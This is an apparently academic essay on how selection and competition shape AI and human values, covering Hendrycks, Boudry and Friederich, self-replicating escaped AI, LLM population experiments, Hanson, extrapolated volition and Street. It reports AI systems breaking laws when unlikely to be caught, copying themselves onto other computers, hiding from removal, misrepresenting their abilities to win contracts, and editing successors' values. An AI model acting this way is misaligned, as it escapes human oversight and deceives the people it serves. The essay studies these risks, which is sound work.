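AI systems can carry values because their choices can show consistent priorities, which developers can copy from one system to the next. Developers can copy, change and delete a system much faster than anyone can raise a child or convert an adult, so selection on values could become much faster. It could also become more deliberate, because a company shapes its next model more closely than any parent shapes a child.

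### Competition between developers

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies, and between armies, will favour AI systems that act against human interests. The argument relies on the claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Selfish behaviour here means anything that helps a system's own information to spread at others' expense, whatever the system intends. Lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals without any plan to spread their genes.

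Hendrycks thinks AI easily meets Lewontin's conditions for selection. AI systems will vary because armies, companies and households want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones, since developers reuse architectures, data and training methods even when they train a model from scratch. And some systems will spread further than others because customers adopt them and rivals imitate them.

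Selfish AI systems might outcompete considerate ones. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also commit crimes when they would be profitable. If the second company earns more as a result, other companies will copy it or lose business to it. Hendrycks concludes that having some developers build considerate systems would not be enough.

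He also expects the process to be fast, because selection depends on the number of generations, not years. A value with a 5% advantage spreads to nearly everyone in 190 generations. That takes about 4,700 years for people, but would take 95 years for AI systems with a new generation every six months and about six months for systems that copied themselves daily.

### Domesticated machines

Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. They focus instead on who controls reproduction. Dogs meet the conditions too, but people decide which dogs breed. If a dog attacks someone, people usually kill it or stop it from breeding, so many breeds are meek and obedient. Humans also decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so present AI is more like a domestic animal than a wild one.

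AI development also differs from natural selection in how variation arises. Engineers make large, planned changes, and companies routinely borrow from one another. A good safety method can therefore spread through an industry without one company's products displacing the rest.

Competition need not erode this control. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators demanded safety and accidents were expensive. They concede that AI has far more uses, which makes its failures harder to list in advance, and that even its designers understand poorly how it works. But people bred animals and plants for millennia without understanding genetics, though they had some bad surprises, such as potatoes that turned poisonous.

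The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are less reassured. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They fear that the first could turn into the second. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy and alter it, so many people with different aims decide which versions spread. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for whatever keeps users engaged. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates this kind of selection by letting less successful users copy the AI agents of more successful ones.

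Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that AI systems still have breeders even if there are many of them, just as thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan. If a chatbot that people can't stop using does harm, somebody's wish for profit explains it, as it did with cigarettes.

This seems right about the cause of the harm, but it matters less for the forecast. Even if every selector were human and far-sighted, the overall result could be one that nobody chose. If each company kept whichever version held its customers' attention longest, the industry might end up with flattering, possessive assistants that no company had set out to build. A large and lasting change of this kind would count as an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense. Boudry and Friederich's argument shows that AI need not become selfish better than it shows that people will get the AI values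 they want. They warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI for lethality.

Müller and colleagues also object that farmers mostly bred animals for traits like milk and fur, which don't affect how easy an animal is to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess computer can only make chess moves, so it is weak evidence about systems that can write software and use bank accounts.

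*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare disasters. If a system does something terrible once in a million uses, ten thousand tests would have about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a billion uses a day would produce about 1,000 such events. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that testing will work this way and answers that breeders always selected on behaviour and appearance. The comparison is limited by scale, since few breeders released a billion copies of one animal.

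### What would end domestication

Domestication ends when AI systems copy themselves without human supervision. If the copies differ in ways they pass on, selection will favour whatever helps them survive and spread, including the ability to resist removal. Müller and colleagues cite research in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting and exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies, but acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities.

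Attempts to remove escaped systems could make the survivors harder to remove, as antibiotics do with bacteria. Suppose one copy in 1,000 can hide, and each clean-up deletes half of those copies and 99% of the rest. Copies that can hide would make up about 5% of the survivors after one clean-up and 71% after two.

Boudry thinks some AI will probably escape in this way eventually. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the escaped ones. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that self-replicating AI in the wild should be illegal. One of his readers pointed out that feral dogs remain friendlier than wolves because their ancestors were pets. Escaped AI systems would also start with values that humans had selected, and might keep those that did little to slow their spread.

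Humans could also keep formal control while deciding less and less. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program that Müller and colleagues discuss, repeatedly rewrites its own code and records how well each version does on programming tests. Boudry counts this as breeding because humans chose the tests. If AI systems also wrote the tests and decided which versions to release, they would be directing their own evolution. Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect this process to produce selfishness, because it would be guided by foresight. But the AI systems would guide it according to their own aims, so any mistakes in the values that humans had given them could persist or grow.

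*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of change that AI development can combine. Darwinian evolution selects among existing models, Lamarckian evolution passes on what earlier models learned, and in agent-directed evolution the agents decide where to look for improvements. Human cultures undergo versions of all three. But parents can only try to influence what their children value, whereas an AI system with enough access could edit its successor's values directly. It might use that power to keep values fixed, which would lead to lock-in instead of endless change.

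Regulators would need a way to detect weakening control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators should assess whether a whole deployment has become able to evolve, and that the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem is of little use to them until someone can measure it.

### Culture without human hosts

AI could change selection on human values even if no AI system ever escaped human control. Norms have always needed people to hold them and pass them on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence has been an imperfect safeguard, keeping culture roughly compatible with human welfare because selection between groups tended to remove norms that badly damaged a community.

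The guardrail eventually limited Shaker celibacy. But if AI systems could hold Shaker beliefs, write Shaker hymns and teach both to other AI systems, the beliefs could keep spreading after the last human Shaker had died.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of culture because it is cheap and people like it. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get elsewhere, and AI can tailor stories and songs to one listener. As more of culture passes through AI, people who avoid AI will miss more of that culture. Selection will then favour material that AI systems find easy to understand and transmit, or that benefits them. Norms could spread without serving humans or even appealing to them.

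Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile character of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies now take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that Sydney spread partly because it was easy for machines to reproduce. However, much of its spread was due to its fame among humans, and companies usually modify their public models to suppress it, as Boudry and Friederich would predict.

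Culture might also change faster. Even AI systems that only tried to please people could test huge numbers of messages and find more addictive entertainment, more persuasive conspiracy theories or more absolutist moral codes. Societies have usually had time to learn to resist harmful ideas, but they might not if new ones spread this quickly.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but has little influence. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better means than ever of making and sharing art but are marginal in modern states. In the worse outcome, ideologies hostile to humans could persist without human supporters.

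The argument covers how the guardrail could weaken, but not how fast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People also keep some influence as customers. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that humans select among algorithms and so shape how machines behave. But this check will weaken if AI increasingly shapes what people want.

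### Conventions among language models

Researchers have begun to test whether shared conventions can arise and spread among AI systems. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a large language model play a naming game. The simulation repeatedly paired two copies at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group used the same letter by round 15. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

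Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. When the only options were Q and M, agents without memory picked each about half the time, but groups settled on M more often. The bias came from how agents reacted to mixed experience. After playing M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, agents running on one model chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing these agents individually before they interacted would not have revealed which convention the group would favour.

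Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25% in a similar experiment with humans. One model's agents abandoned the weaker letter without outside pressure.

This is evidence about coordination, not selection, since no agent died or left successors. It is also weak evidence about values, because the agents' goal was to earn points and any letter served that goal equally well. But moral norms that people hold partly because others do might have similar hidden biases and tipping points. Ashery and colleagues suggest testing norms about gender and race.

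Agents can also behave alike without sharing a norm, so Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, asked agents playing a game what contribution they considered typical and what they considered acceptable. Twelve agents in groups of four played 20 rounds, in which each could give up to 10 points to a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group. Each point given returned only 0.4 to the giver, but the group earned the most in total if everyone gave all 10. Muralidharan and colleagues ran each version of the game ten times with each of four fairly small models.

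Agents came to agree on what contribution was typical and, less closely, on what was acceptable. When groups could talk, the standard deviation between agents fell from 0.85 to 0.10 points for typical contributions, and from 1.01 to 0.32 for acceptable ones. With three of the four models, agents also moved their next contribution towards what they had called acceptable. Low contributors got worse ratings and fewer chances to choose their groups, but this changed their behaviour much less than discussion did.

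These agents endorsed a standard and tended to follow it, which is closer to having a value than agreeing on a letter is. But merely asking about expectations raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 points, so the questions may have helped create the norm they measured. The experiment also did not test whether agents cared about fairness for its own sake.

### Selection in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added selection. In each run, 20 agents did arithmetic for 25 rounds. They used the same model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for errors but charged agents 1 unit for each token, a word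 or part of a word, they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the model wrote a replacement by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. A third version removed and copied agents at random. Agents never learned the rules or saw their results.

| Condition (average of ten runs) | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
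| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random copying | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers, because agents that showed their working used more tokens and went bankrupt. The surviving prompts included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every final agent descended from a single founder.

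This result complicates the comparison with domestic animals. Humans designed the market and controlled all the copying, but selection for one trait still ruined another linked to it. A developer who selected AI systems for low running costs or pleasant conversation might similarly change their honesty without meaning to.

The random version measures the effect of copying alone, which corresponds to the transmission term in the Price equation. Accuracy rose by 29 points in that version. The model may have tended to ask for more careful work whenever it rewrote a prompt, but with ten runs the rise could be chance. Some of the improvement in the market with fines may therefore have come from rewriting, while in the other market selection had to overcome any tendency of rewriting to raise accuracy.

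Pilgrim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that lacked this control. Agents played a donation game for ten generations, and the most successful half of each generation advised the next. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5. Pilgrim and colleagues also describe work by Ying and co-authors in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts, much as Hendrycks would expect, but they changed through individual adaptation, not selection on a population.

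A prompt that tells a model to put accuracy before speed resembles a value, but it does not change the model itself, and one edit can remove it. Values that developers train into a model may respond to selection differently. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) suggests that most research on AI norms limits in advance what it can find, because researchers design how norms will spread, give agents human-like ways of reasoning about norms, or test for human abilities. They could therefore miss a norm unlike any human one.

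### Whether the same reasoning condemns human descendants

If nobody can predict the values that training produces, nobody may be able to predict the values of changed human descendants either. Hanson raised this problem in September 2025, on the day Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarised their argument roughly like this:

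1. Knowing what selection or training rewarded tells you little about what a mind will want in new conditions. It would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception.
2. So nobody can predict what today's AI systems will want once they are far more powerful.
3. Most of the things they could want would lead them to kill us.

They also think that joy is rare among possible minds, so a world of such systems would probably contain little of value. Hanson objected that the same reasoning applies to our descendants, who will also change through selection and training. It implies that they will be joyless and will kill anyone weaker than themselves. Someone who doesn't believe this about our descendants has to explain what makes AI different.

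Some people answer that AI will change faster. Hanson replied that cultural change should be fast as well, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time rather than the pace at which the creatures involved experience events. But clock time matters to people alive now. If values change over three centuries, everyone alive today can live out their life among people much like themselves, but not if the same change takes five years. Clock time also matters to anyone who hopes that human reflection can keep up, because people can't think much faster than they already do.

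Others answer that human desires are less pliable than those of AI systems. Hanson saw much less difference, because he thought culture makes people quite pliable. Surveys partly support both sides, since most adults rarely change their views permanently but societies have changed greatly over generations. Even so, no culture can alter every part of a brain the way a developer can alter every part of a model.

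The best reply to Hanson's objection is that humans share a nature. Garfinkel's view that biology strongly biases human values would explain why descendants are less risky than AI. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares hold this view and underrate culture relative to DNA. If they are right about DNA, his objection is weak until people can redesign their genes or minds. After that it may apply fully, but Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the conclusion and worry about those descendants too.

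Hanson also doubted their premises. He thinks that joy may be common, that past training must allow some predictions, and that people might influence AI for a long time by choosing which behaviour to reward. Such influence would be continued domestication, so it depends on humans continuing to control which systems survive.

When the post reappeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, two readers debated how predictable trained values are. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was foreseeable because evolution gives creatures rough detectors for useful things, and a new product can trigger a detector without being useful. Developers might therefore predict many of the ways AI values will go wrong. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism in this way. Grunewald accepted that Lieder's theory might show that such failures are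 very likely, but doubted that this would help much in building safer AI.

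## Whether selected change defeats extrapolated reflection as a target

Someone could accept nearly all of Hanson's forecasts and still want a powerful AI to serve extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and had grown further together. Critics who think selection undermines this target have made at least five arguments, which concern the future of values, the way ideas spread in debate, the conditions under which people reflect, the origins of the values they start from, and the difficulty of reflecting while rivals compete. A reply to one argument often doesn't answer the others.

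### Forecasts and hypothetical wishes

The simplest argument goes like this:

1. Selection will determine most of what future people and machines value, and reflection will determine little of it.
2. The values people would reach by reflection are worth aiming at only if people are likely to reach them.
3. So those values are not worth aiming at.

The second premise is hard to defend. A doctor can try to do what an unconscious patient would have wanted, even if the patient will never wake up to confirm it. In Yudkowsky's design the AI does the extrapolating, so nobody has to spend centuries in thought. If people are unlikely to reflect for themselves, that may even be a reason to have a machine work out what they would conclude.

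The forecast still matters because an extrapolation has to start from particular people, and selection influences who they are. At today's rates of birth and retention, in 300 years there would be about 5.8 billion Amish and 1.9 billion other people. An AI that extrapolated everyone alive then, with equal weight, would start from a population that was three quarters Amish, compared with about one person in 20,000 today.

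Enough reflection may or may not bring the two results together. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, with a computer scientist, who wonders whether a huge random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation of living and dying cells, could end up empty. A hunter who learned enough mathematics might come to share that curiosity, but it's just as easy to imagine one who learned all of it and still preferred hunting. So the forecast of endless value change doesn't refute the proposal, but the result may depend on when someone switches the machine on.

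### Ideas that win debates

If people, or a computer's models of them, debate for a very long time, ideas that persuade listeners and get repeated will become more common whether or not they are right. A reader of Hanson's 2021 post *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* warned that values might end up "dominated by most effectively replicating parasitising memes", meaning ideas that spread well but may have no other merit. The worry applies even if the debate is hypothetical, because a faithful model of a debate would have the same fault. The American polling on moral arguments gives the worry some support, since people can find a bad argument relevant.

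The worry that an argument can win without being sound requires a standard of soundness that doesn't depend on winning. One option is to call an argument sound for someone if they would still accept its conclusion after checking every step and learning why it persuaded them.

Imagine a society that spends ten thousand years debating one moral question. There are two answers, one with a sound argument behind it and one with a catchy but unsound argument. Everyone discusses the question once a year with a random person. When two people disagree, the sound argument converts a listener 2% of the time and the catchy one 3% of the time. If p is the share of people who hold the sound answer, the change in p each year is about

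−0.01 × p(1 − p).

If one person in a million believes the catchy answer at the start, half the population will believe it after about 1,400 years, and 99% after about 1,800. More time for debate makes things worse, because the effect of a small difference in catchiness has longer to build up.

Now suppose some listeners check what they hear. Checking leads them to reject the unsound argument 80% of the time and, by mistake, the sound one 10% of the time.

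| Listeners who check | Sound argument converts | Catchy argument converts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 3.00% |
| 25% | 1.95% | 2.40% |
| 50% | 1.90% | 1.80% |
| All | 1.80% | 0.60% |

The sound answer wins if more than about 45% of listeners check the arguments, and a longer debate then helps it. But a catchy argument that converted more than 9% of unwary listeners would win even if everyone checked. People also keep inventing arguments. If they invent one unsound argument a year and one in 1,000 can get past the checks, about ten will get through in ten thousand years. Checking favours unsound arguments that look sound, so the checks would have to keep improving.

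Other safeguards would help against particular errors. If people couldn't see how popular a view was or who held it, they couldn't adopt it out of conformity or admiration. Splitting the debate between isolated groups would expose views that caught on by accident, since groups that had followed different fashions would reach different answers. It wouldn't expose a mistake that appeals to everyone for the same reason, such as a flattering picture of human importance. Telling people why an idea spread is a more direct test, because someone who learns that they accepted it mostly because the speaker was charming can ask whether they still believe it.

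An AI that only modelled the debate could use all of these, and Yudkowsky allowed the procedure to leave out some social dynamics. But somebody has to decide which kinds of persuasion to leave out, and if the extrapolated people decide, a catchy argument may influence their choice.

Competition between groups might also be a safeguard. Participants in a discussion of *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, a proposal to let people think about what they want without having to compete while they do so, disagree about this. The more optimistic view is that a few groups will reason badly and competition will weed them out. The more pessimistic view is that nearly every group will go wrong, and that progress requires repeatedly splitting groups and letting selection work on them. One participant saw little evidence that permanent backsliding of this kind would be widespread. Either way, competition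 is a poor test of values, because it removes groups that fail, and a group can prosper on cruel or false beliefs.

This argument gives strong reason to doubt that a long enough debate will arrive at good values by itself. A designed extrapolation has a better chance, but only if its designers can tell persuasion from manipulation better than the people they are modelling can.

### Rich or poor, angry or calm

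A reader of Hanson's 2018 post objected that information isn't the only thing that changes what people want. Wealth, status and mood do too, and knowing more or thinking faster doesn't show which condition to trust. If no condition has special authority, extrapolating one person's wants under different conditions may give different results, and "what people would want" may not have a single answer.

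Yudkowsky's definition already contains part of a reply, since it has the AI follow people's wishes "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". The AI could extrapolate everyone's wishes under many conditions and act only on those that appear in every case. For example, someone might want lower taxes if rich and higher benefits if poor, but want their children to live either way.

However, fewer wishes would qualify. Rich or poor, high or low status, and angry or calm make eight combinations. If each wish had an independent 90% chance of surviving each combination, only about 43% of wishes would survive all eight. The true share would probably be higher, since a wish that survives one combination is more likely to survive the next. Unless something restrains competition, selection will also continue to determine whatever the AI leaves undecided.

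Another reply is that extrapolation can follow people's own views about which of their states to trust. Yudkowsky wanted wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Most people trust their calm judgement over their furious one, and many would admit it even while furious, so calm has a claim to authority. It is harder to decide between wealth and poverty, because a rich person may say that poverty narrows the mind to the next meal, while a poor person may say that comfort makes people forget what matters. If each condition leads people to trust that same condition, asking them how to extrapolate reproduces the original disagreement.

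In their conversation *Can We Change Values?* on Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard each give a reason to doubt that consistency is a neutral test of values. Hanson notes that someone who wants a blue pen today and a red one tomorrow can deny any conflict by saying that their values depend on context. If people take this far enough, nobody can use inconsistency to criticise them. Callard adds that someone who is bothered by inconsistency is criticising their values from the standpoint of another value, consistency itself.

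Differences between people add to the difficulty. *CEV*, an online discussion of whether coherence and extrapolation conflict, includes the claim that coherence gets harder the further one extrapolates, because people's ideas of who they wish they were differ so widely. The proposed remedy is to find humanity's coherent volition first and then extrapolate it.

Extrapolating people's values before averaging them can give the opposite result from averaging first. Suppose three people rate how much strangers' interests should count, on a scale from 0 to 10, and answer 4, 4 and 9. Suppose also that long thought pushes any answer below 5 down to 0 and any answer above 5 up to 10. Extrapolating each person's answer first gives 0, 0 and 10, so two of the three end up indifferent to strangers. Averaging first gives about 5.7, which long thought pushes up to 10.

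There may still be a target despite this argument, because a calm person and an angry one may disagree about prisons and still agree about famine. But the target is probably a range of outcomes, and some of the designers' choices would decide where in that range the AI ends up. The designers would need to justify those choices separately, because calling the target "extrapolated" doesn't justify them.

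### Values that selection produced

Even a flawless procedure would start from values that earlier selection helped produce. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that this is a serious problem for realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes.

Street starts from the observation that people across many cultures think they have reason to survive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should repay kindness. They could in principle have believed the opposite, but creatures that sought out predators and attacked their offspring would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees seem to have similar tendencies. Street thinks genes shaped human moral judgements indirectly, by giving people a basic feeling that certain responses are called for. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt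 that killing other men's infants was called for, and our considered moral views would probably be different too.

Realists then have to explain how selection is related to the independent truths they posit. If there is no relation, selection shaped our judgements independently of those truths, and it would take remarkable luck for our judgements to be right. Realists can reply that seeing the truth about value helped our ancestors survive. Street thinks it is simpler to say that people who judged that they should help their children did help them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true.

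Street questions whether reflection can correct selection's influence on our values, since people can test a judgement about value only against their other judgements about value, together with the facts. If most of the judgements they started with are wrong, reflecting is like "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools". Street notes that one could build a similar dilemma from any strong enough influence on our values, genetic or not. That would include the cultural selection that Hanson describes.

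This counts against the hope that extrapolation will discover moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. But Yudkowsky defined his target as what people would want, and Street's own solution fits that definition well. Street prefers antirealism, on which truths about value depend on the attitudes of the people who value things. On one version, you have a reason to do something if you would judge that you do in reflective equilibrium. On this view, breaking a bone is bad because we take it to be bad and that judgement survives scrutiny by our other judgements. Selection gave us the judgements we begin with, but that is no more a problem for this view than any other origin would be.

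Street holds this view even about pain, the realist's most promising example. If a drug made a patient enjoy the sensation of a broken leg, the patient would still have a reason to let the leg heal, because they need to walk, but it's hard to see why the sensation itself would be bad. If we say that a sensation is pain only when the creature wants it to stop, we admit that its badness depends on an attitude.

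Antirealism creates a problem for using our extrapolated values to guide the distant future. Lion-like humans would have had a different reflective equilibrium, and so will descendants who have been through another thousand years of selection. On Street's view, neither group need be mistaken. An AI that held those descendants to our equilibrium would be favoring our values over theirs. People may defend that as loyalty to what they care about, but they can't also claim that it corrects an error.

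The course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a common realist answer to Street, that if her reasoning defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief. What we have reason to believe would then depend on our attitudes, which seems crazy. If this answer works, there may be truths about value that are independent of our attitudes, and extrapolation could miss them.

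#### Debunking inside and outside the procedure

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask what evolutionary debunking arguments mean for AI. They compare selection to a pill. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Philosophers have used such arguments against all moral beliefs at once and against particular ones, such as egoism, the wish for retribution and the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

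An extrapolation can take many of these arguments into account, because the people in it would know evolutionary history along with other facts. In one of Dale and Saad's examples, someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up that belief on reflection if they knew how it had evolved. If moral facts are whatever such reflection would settle on, the belief is already mistaken.

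But designers must also decide whose wishes to include and how to combine them, and debunking arguments may apply to those decisions too. Designers might leave out digital minds because of a bias that arose from the kinds of partner our ancestors could cooperate with. They might choose a procedure because it seems fair, when their sense of fairness evolved because it helped groups survive. The extrapolation can correct such choices only if it can revise its own rules, as Yudkowsky intended, and even then it would use the original rules to make the first revisions.

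An AI could also take debunking too far. If it learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice has tribal origins, it might then reject the importance of friends and family, which may have similar origins. Dale and Saad therefore want AI systems to err on the side of changing their values too little. Responding badly to a debunking argument could make almost any safe and powerful AI dangerous, whereas responding well wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe.

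Dale and Saad suggest putting power in a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement. If an unsound argument had an independent 30% chance of convincing each of three members, it would convince all three 2.7% of the time. But members built on the same model would probably share many mistakes, so the true figure could be much closer to 30%. They concede that the design suits situations where waiting is safe, which may not include a close race with less cautious rivals.

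#### Which causes to endorse

In his 2023 post *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, Hanson draws a very different lesson from the same history. He observes that most people absorb their culture's values and mix in some personality, experience and perhaps thought. This mixture guides them well enough in the world they know, but if they faced a random choice from among all possible choices, they would hardly know what to do and would react to surface details. Philosophers and futurists who judge very strange futures mostly project their own culture's values onto them, without allowing for the accidents that shaped those values.

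To do better, people need some idea of which influences on them were errors. Hanson describes two extremes. You could embrace every accident that affected your choices, and treat each choice as part of who you now are. Or you could see yourself as mainly a product of genetic and cultural selection, whose core value is to keep winning that competition. Anything in you that won't help your descendants succeed in the long run would then be a random error to find and reject. Hanson knows of no principled way to draw a line between the extremes. He finds it hard to accept embracing every accident, so he is tempted to treat winning as his core value. This is a claim about what he should want, separate from his forecasts about what descendants will want.

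One reader replied that people can admit that their values are accidents of biology, time and place and still apply them to distant futures. On this view, without moral facts independent of anyone's mind, there is no right answer to discover, so people have to choose, much as they choose whether to eat a piece of cake.

Another reader made a point similar to the one about a million mindless frogs. If your descendants became mouse-like rodents, and aliens who liked them carried them all over the galaxy, they would be winning the competition by a wide margin. But the reader expected Hanson to prefer far fewer descendants who were intelligent and confined to Earth. Anyone with that preference is already choosing descendants by their traits, and can also consider traits such as honesty or kindness.

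These replies seem right, and Street's antirealism helps to explain why. Hanson looks to the causes of our values to draw the line. In reflective equilibrium, people draw it by asking which values they still endorse once they know the causes, so they may keep one accidental value and reject another. A person might keep a love of music that began by chance and drop a prejudice that helped their ancestors win wars. The line may not be sharp, and two people may draw it differently, but this is the problem of multiple answers again, and it gives no special reason to adopt winning as a goal.

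Hanson's doubt about strange cases is harder to dismiss. If people's values don't cover most possible worlds, there may be no fact about what they would want in those worlds, and an AI that gave an answer would be making it up.

*Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023) leans a little towards Hanson's view. It argues that most human values are better explained as means to other ends, and that people exaggerate how many things they want for their own sake. It adds that the more particular our demands on the distant future are, the less likely we are to get what we want. But it does not count every successor as a descendant, and it excludes AI systems whose developers give them whatever values are easiest to implement.

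Others would use evolution to define the target. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* suggests that a scientific theory of why people value things could replace extrapolated volition, and could also identify when people are wrong, for example in conditions unlike those they evolved in. Identifying errors this way works for a taste for sugar that makes people ill, but less well for contraception, which many people are glad to have even though it also separates a desire from its evolutionary function.

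### Reflecting while others compete

Hanson's 2021 attack on the long reflection concerns what it would take to hold one. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, he quotes proposals for pauses of anything from a few centuries to a million years, during which humanity would avoid irreversible steps. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many small choices move together, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost.
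2. To prevent such changes for centuries, someone would have to control far more of life than it takes to prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. This would deserve the name of world government.
3. People who lived under it would get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to see it as ideal.
4. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, and the pause might never end.

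The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Hanson quotes at length, had hoped to secure humanity's survival with a minimum of binding international rules. Hanson argues that such rules might prevent a few specific disasters but could not prevent ordinary irreversible change.

The third step is that values can also change during the pause. Suppose 20 groups must all agree to end the pause, and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing. The chance that all agree is 12%. If growing up in a static world lowers each group's chance to 70%, the chance that all agree falls to 0.08%. The regime would then have changed people's values without persuading them by argument, though it was supposed to protect those values while people examined them.

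*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the reply that human societies hardly changed for most of history, so people can evidently live with stasis. This is a weak precedent, since early societies stayed much the same because nobody knew how to do better, whereas a long reflection would have to forbid improvements that people knew were possible. Another participant gave the example of ageing. It's hard to believe that a society would fund research on Alzheimer's disease and then ban every treatment that took people past 120 until the reflection was over.

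A better reply is that the pause could forbid only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, and allow many that would be very hard to reverse. But a critic in the discussion pointed out that if a change counts as reversible whenever enough effort could undo it, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible. If the rules permit most change, they also permit most of the selection that the pause was meant to hold off.

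Some participants thought the alternatives were worse, including human extinction and severe value drift among copied and edited minds. One, apparently Hanson, preferred an unconstrained version of the future in his book *The Age of Em* to an eternal long reflection. In that future, computer emulations of human brains run the economy, and he said it contained a great deal of what he valued. So the dispute is about values as well as feasibility.

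Stopping progress might also make people worse at reflecting. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could undermine rationality and the capacity for moral progress. That seems plausible, since people often learn what they value by trying things. Abolitionists and their opponents, for example, could argue from the experience of societies that had already freed their slaves.

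Together, these objections make a long, worldwide pause look both unlikely and risky. A participant in the forum discussion suggested a moratorium of a few decades on one technology. That would be easier to organise, but most other change would continue.

#### Computing the answer instead

Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't need a pause of this kind. An AI would compute the result of reflection from what it knew about people, while they carried on with their lives. If it could model human thought 10,000 times as fast as people think, ten thousand years of reflection would take one year. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, even a group that stopped growing for that year to wait for the answer would fall only about 5% behind. The group wouldn't have to stop growing, because AI systems could gather resources for it and leave the question of how to use them until later.

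Whether an AI could make the prediction depends on how orderly human values are. Our choices show only a small part of what we care about, so an AI would have to infer the rest. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that it could, because human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others. Certain statistical models of how people think could therefore infer a person's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. For instance, someone who wants their children to be healthy will probably want a town they have never visited to have clean water if their children are about to move there.

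This kind of inference should work best for values that serve as means to other values. It's less clear that it could reveal what people would want for its own sake after ten thousand years of thought, especially if Hanson and Callard's imagined pen buyer is typical and many human wishes have little structure for an AI to infer from.

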